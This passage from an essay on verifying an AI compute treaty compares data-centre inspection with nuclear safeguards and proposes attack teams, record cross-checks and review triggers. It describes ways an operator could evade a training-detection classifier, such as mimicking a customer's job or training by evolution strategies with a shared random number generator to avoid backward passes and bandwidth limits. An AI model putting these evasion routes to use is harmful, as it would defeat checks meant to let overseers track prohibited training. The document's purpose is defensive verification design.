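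Inspectors could save time by grouping similar windows. If 80 of the 100 windows come from one new customer's job, a single explanation may cover them all. But an operator who knew this could make training look like that job. If eight of the 80 windows were training and inspectors examined ten at random, they would have about a 67% chance of picking at least one of the eight.

Ignoring the unresolved cases would be dangerous at a large site. Over a year, 1% of the example site's capacity is about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly an eighth of the goal quantity. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1% of capacity is 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than the goal quantity. The verifier could therefore count unexplained windows as unaccounted computation in the compute balance.

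To test the new answer, the tester has to keep some kinds of both honest work and prohibited training out of the training data. Otherwise the 1% rate would apply only to the kinds of customers' jobs that the classifier was trained on. The new answer also doesn't help detect prohibited activity that resembles work in the training data, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

### Attackers without an assigned route

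Besides the teams assigned to single routes, at least one team should receive only the goal quantity and the deadline. This team should be free to use any means available to a state, and should also try methods that engineers have rejected as inefficient.

Evolution strategies might be a counterpart to electromagnetic separation. A developer makes small random changes to a model's weights, runs the altered versions to see which do better, and shifts the weights toward those versions. This needs only forward passes, but developers rarely train large models this way because calculating gradients is usually far more efficient.

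A classifier that looks for backward passes would miss training that doesn't use them. Chips that use the same random number generator can each reconstruct the changes to the weights, so they only have to exchange scores. Limits on bandwidth, or on new weights entering the data centre, would offer little protection. Rerunning the declared jobs might still expose the training, because an altered model would often give different answers than the declared one.

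The method may be too inefficient to matter. If the treaty counts operations, an operator who uses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP this way would probably get a much weaker model than from ordinary training. The test team could find out how much weaker, which is better than excluding the method because nobody uses it now.

### Comparing records that should agree

The North Korean samples were useful because the plutonium and the waste should have had the same history. A deployed AI model should likewise match its operator's training records. If a state declares no training for a year but the model it sells becomes much better at mathematics, inspectors would have a reason to ask how.

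The improvement could have an innocent explanation, such as better software around the model, and it wouldn't show where any training took place or how much computation the training used. But this comparison doesn't depend on how the operator disguised the training, so it can reveal routes that are missing from the catalogue. It fails if the state keeps the new model secret.

Inspectors can make similar comparisons with records kept for other purposes. The pumps at Dair Alzour were evidence because their capacity and connections did not match Syria's account. At a data centre, cooling demand should match the reported activity, and customers' bills should match the amount of inference. Bills from companies outside the operator's control are better evidence than the operator's own summary.

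### When to revise the list

Nearly six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the Board's approval of the Additional Protocol. The parties to an AI agreement would have to revise its tests sooner, because six years of algorithmic progress at the eight-month halving rate would cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about 500-fold.

The two parts of Programme 93+2 suggest a way to avoid some of the delay. The agreement could let the verifier add test cases and hire new attack teams without asking the parties. New sensors or access to more buildings would probably still need their consent. The parties could also agree that certain events require a review within 30 days:

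| Event | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| Somebody discovers a violation by other means | Finds out why the classifier missed it and adds the route |
| An attack team succeeds with a method outside the catalogue | Adds a row to the grid and retests the classifier |
| Unrecognised windows stay well above the expected rate for a month | Identifies the new workload and reviews the known classes |
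| Two records disagree and the operator cannot explain why | Requests access and looks for routes that could explain the difference |
| Research makes an excluded disguise cheaper or faster | Restores the excluded test cases |

Lists are still useful despite these failures. Safeguards on Iraq's declared fuel closed off an easier source of weapon material, or at least made using it conspicuous. A written list also lets outsiders see what is missing. Rosenthal and colleagues can point out that dual-use items are absent because the Protocol's lists are explicit. A developer cannot build a classifier to detect "anything suspicious", because nobody could say whether it had passed a test.

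A good score can mislead people who forget which routes the list covered. The IAEA's announcement of November 1990 applied only to "material under safeguards", and that qualification turned out to matter more than the result. The classifier's result sheet should therefore include the verifier's record of excluded cases. For the 1,157-day runs, the entry might read "too slow; review if training methods improve". If an analyst in the 1980s had written "obsolete" next to electromagnetic separation, a colleague could at least have asked whether Iraq might use it anyway.
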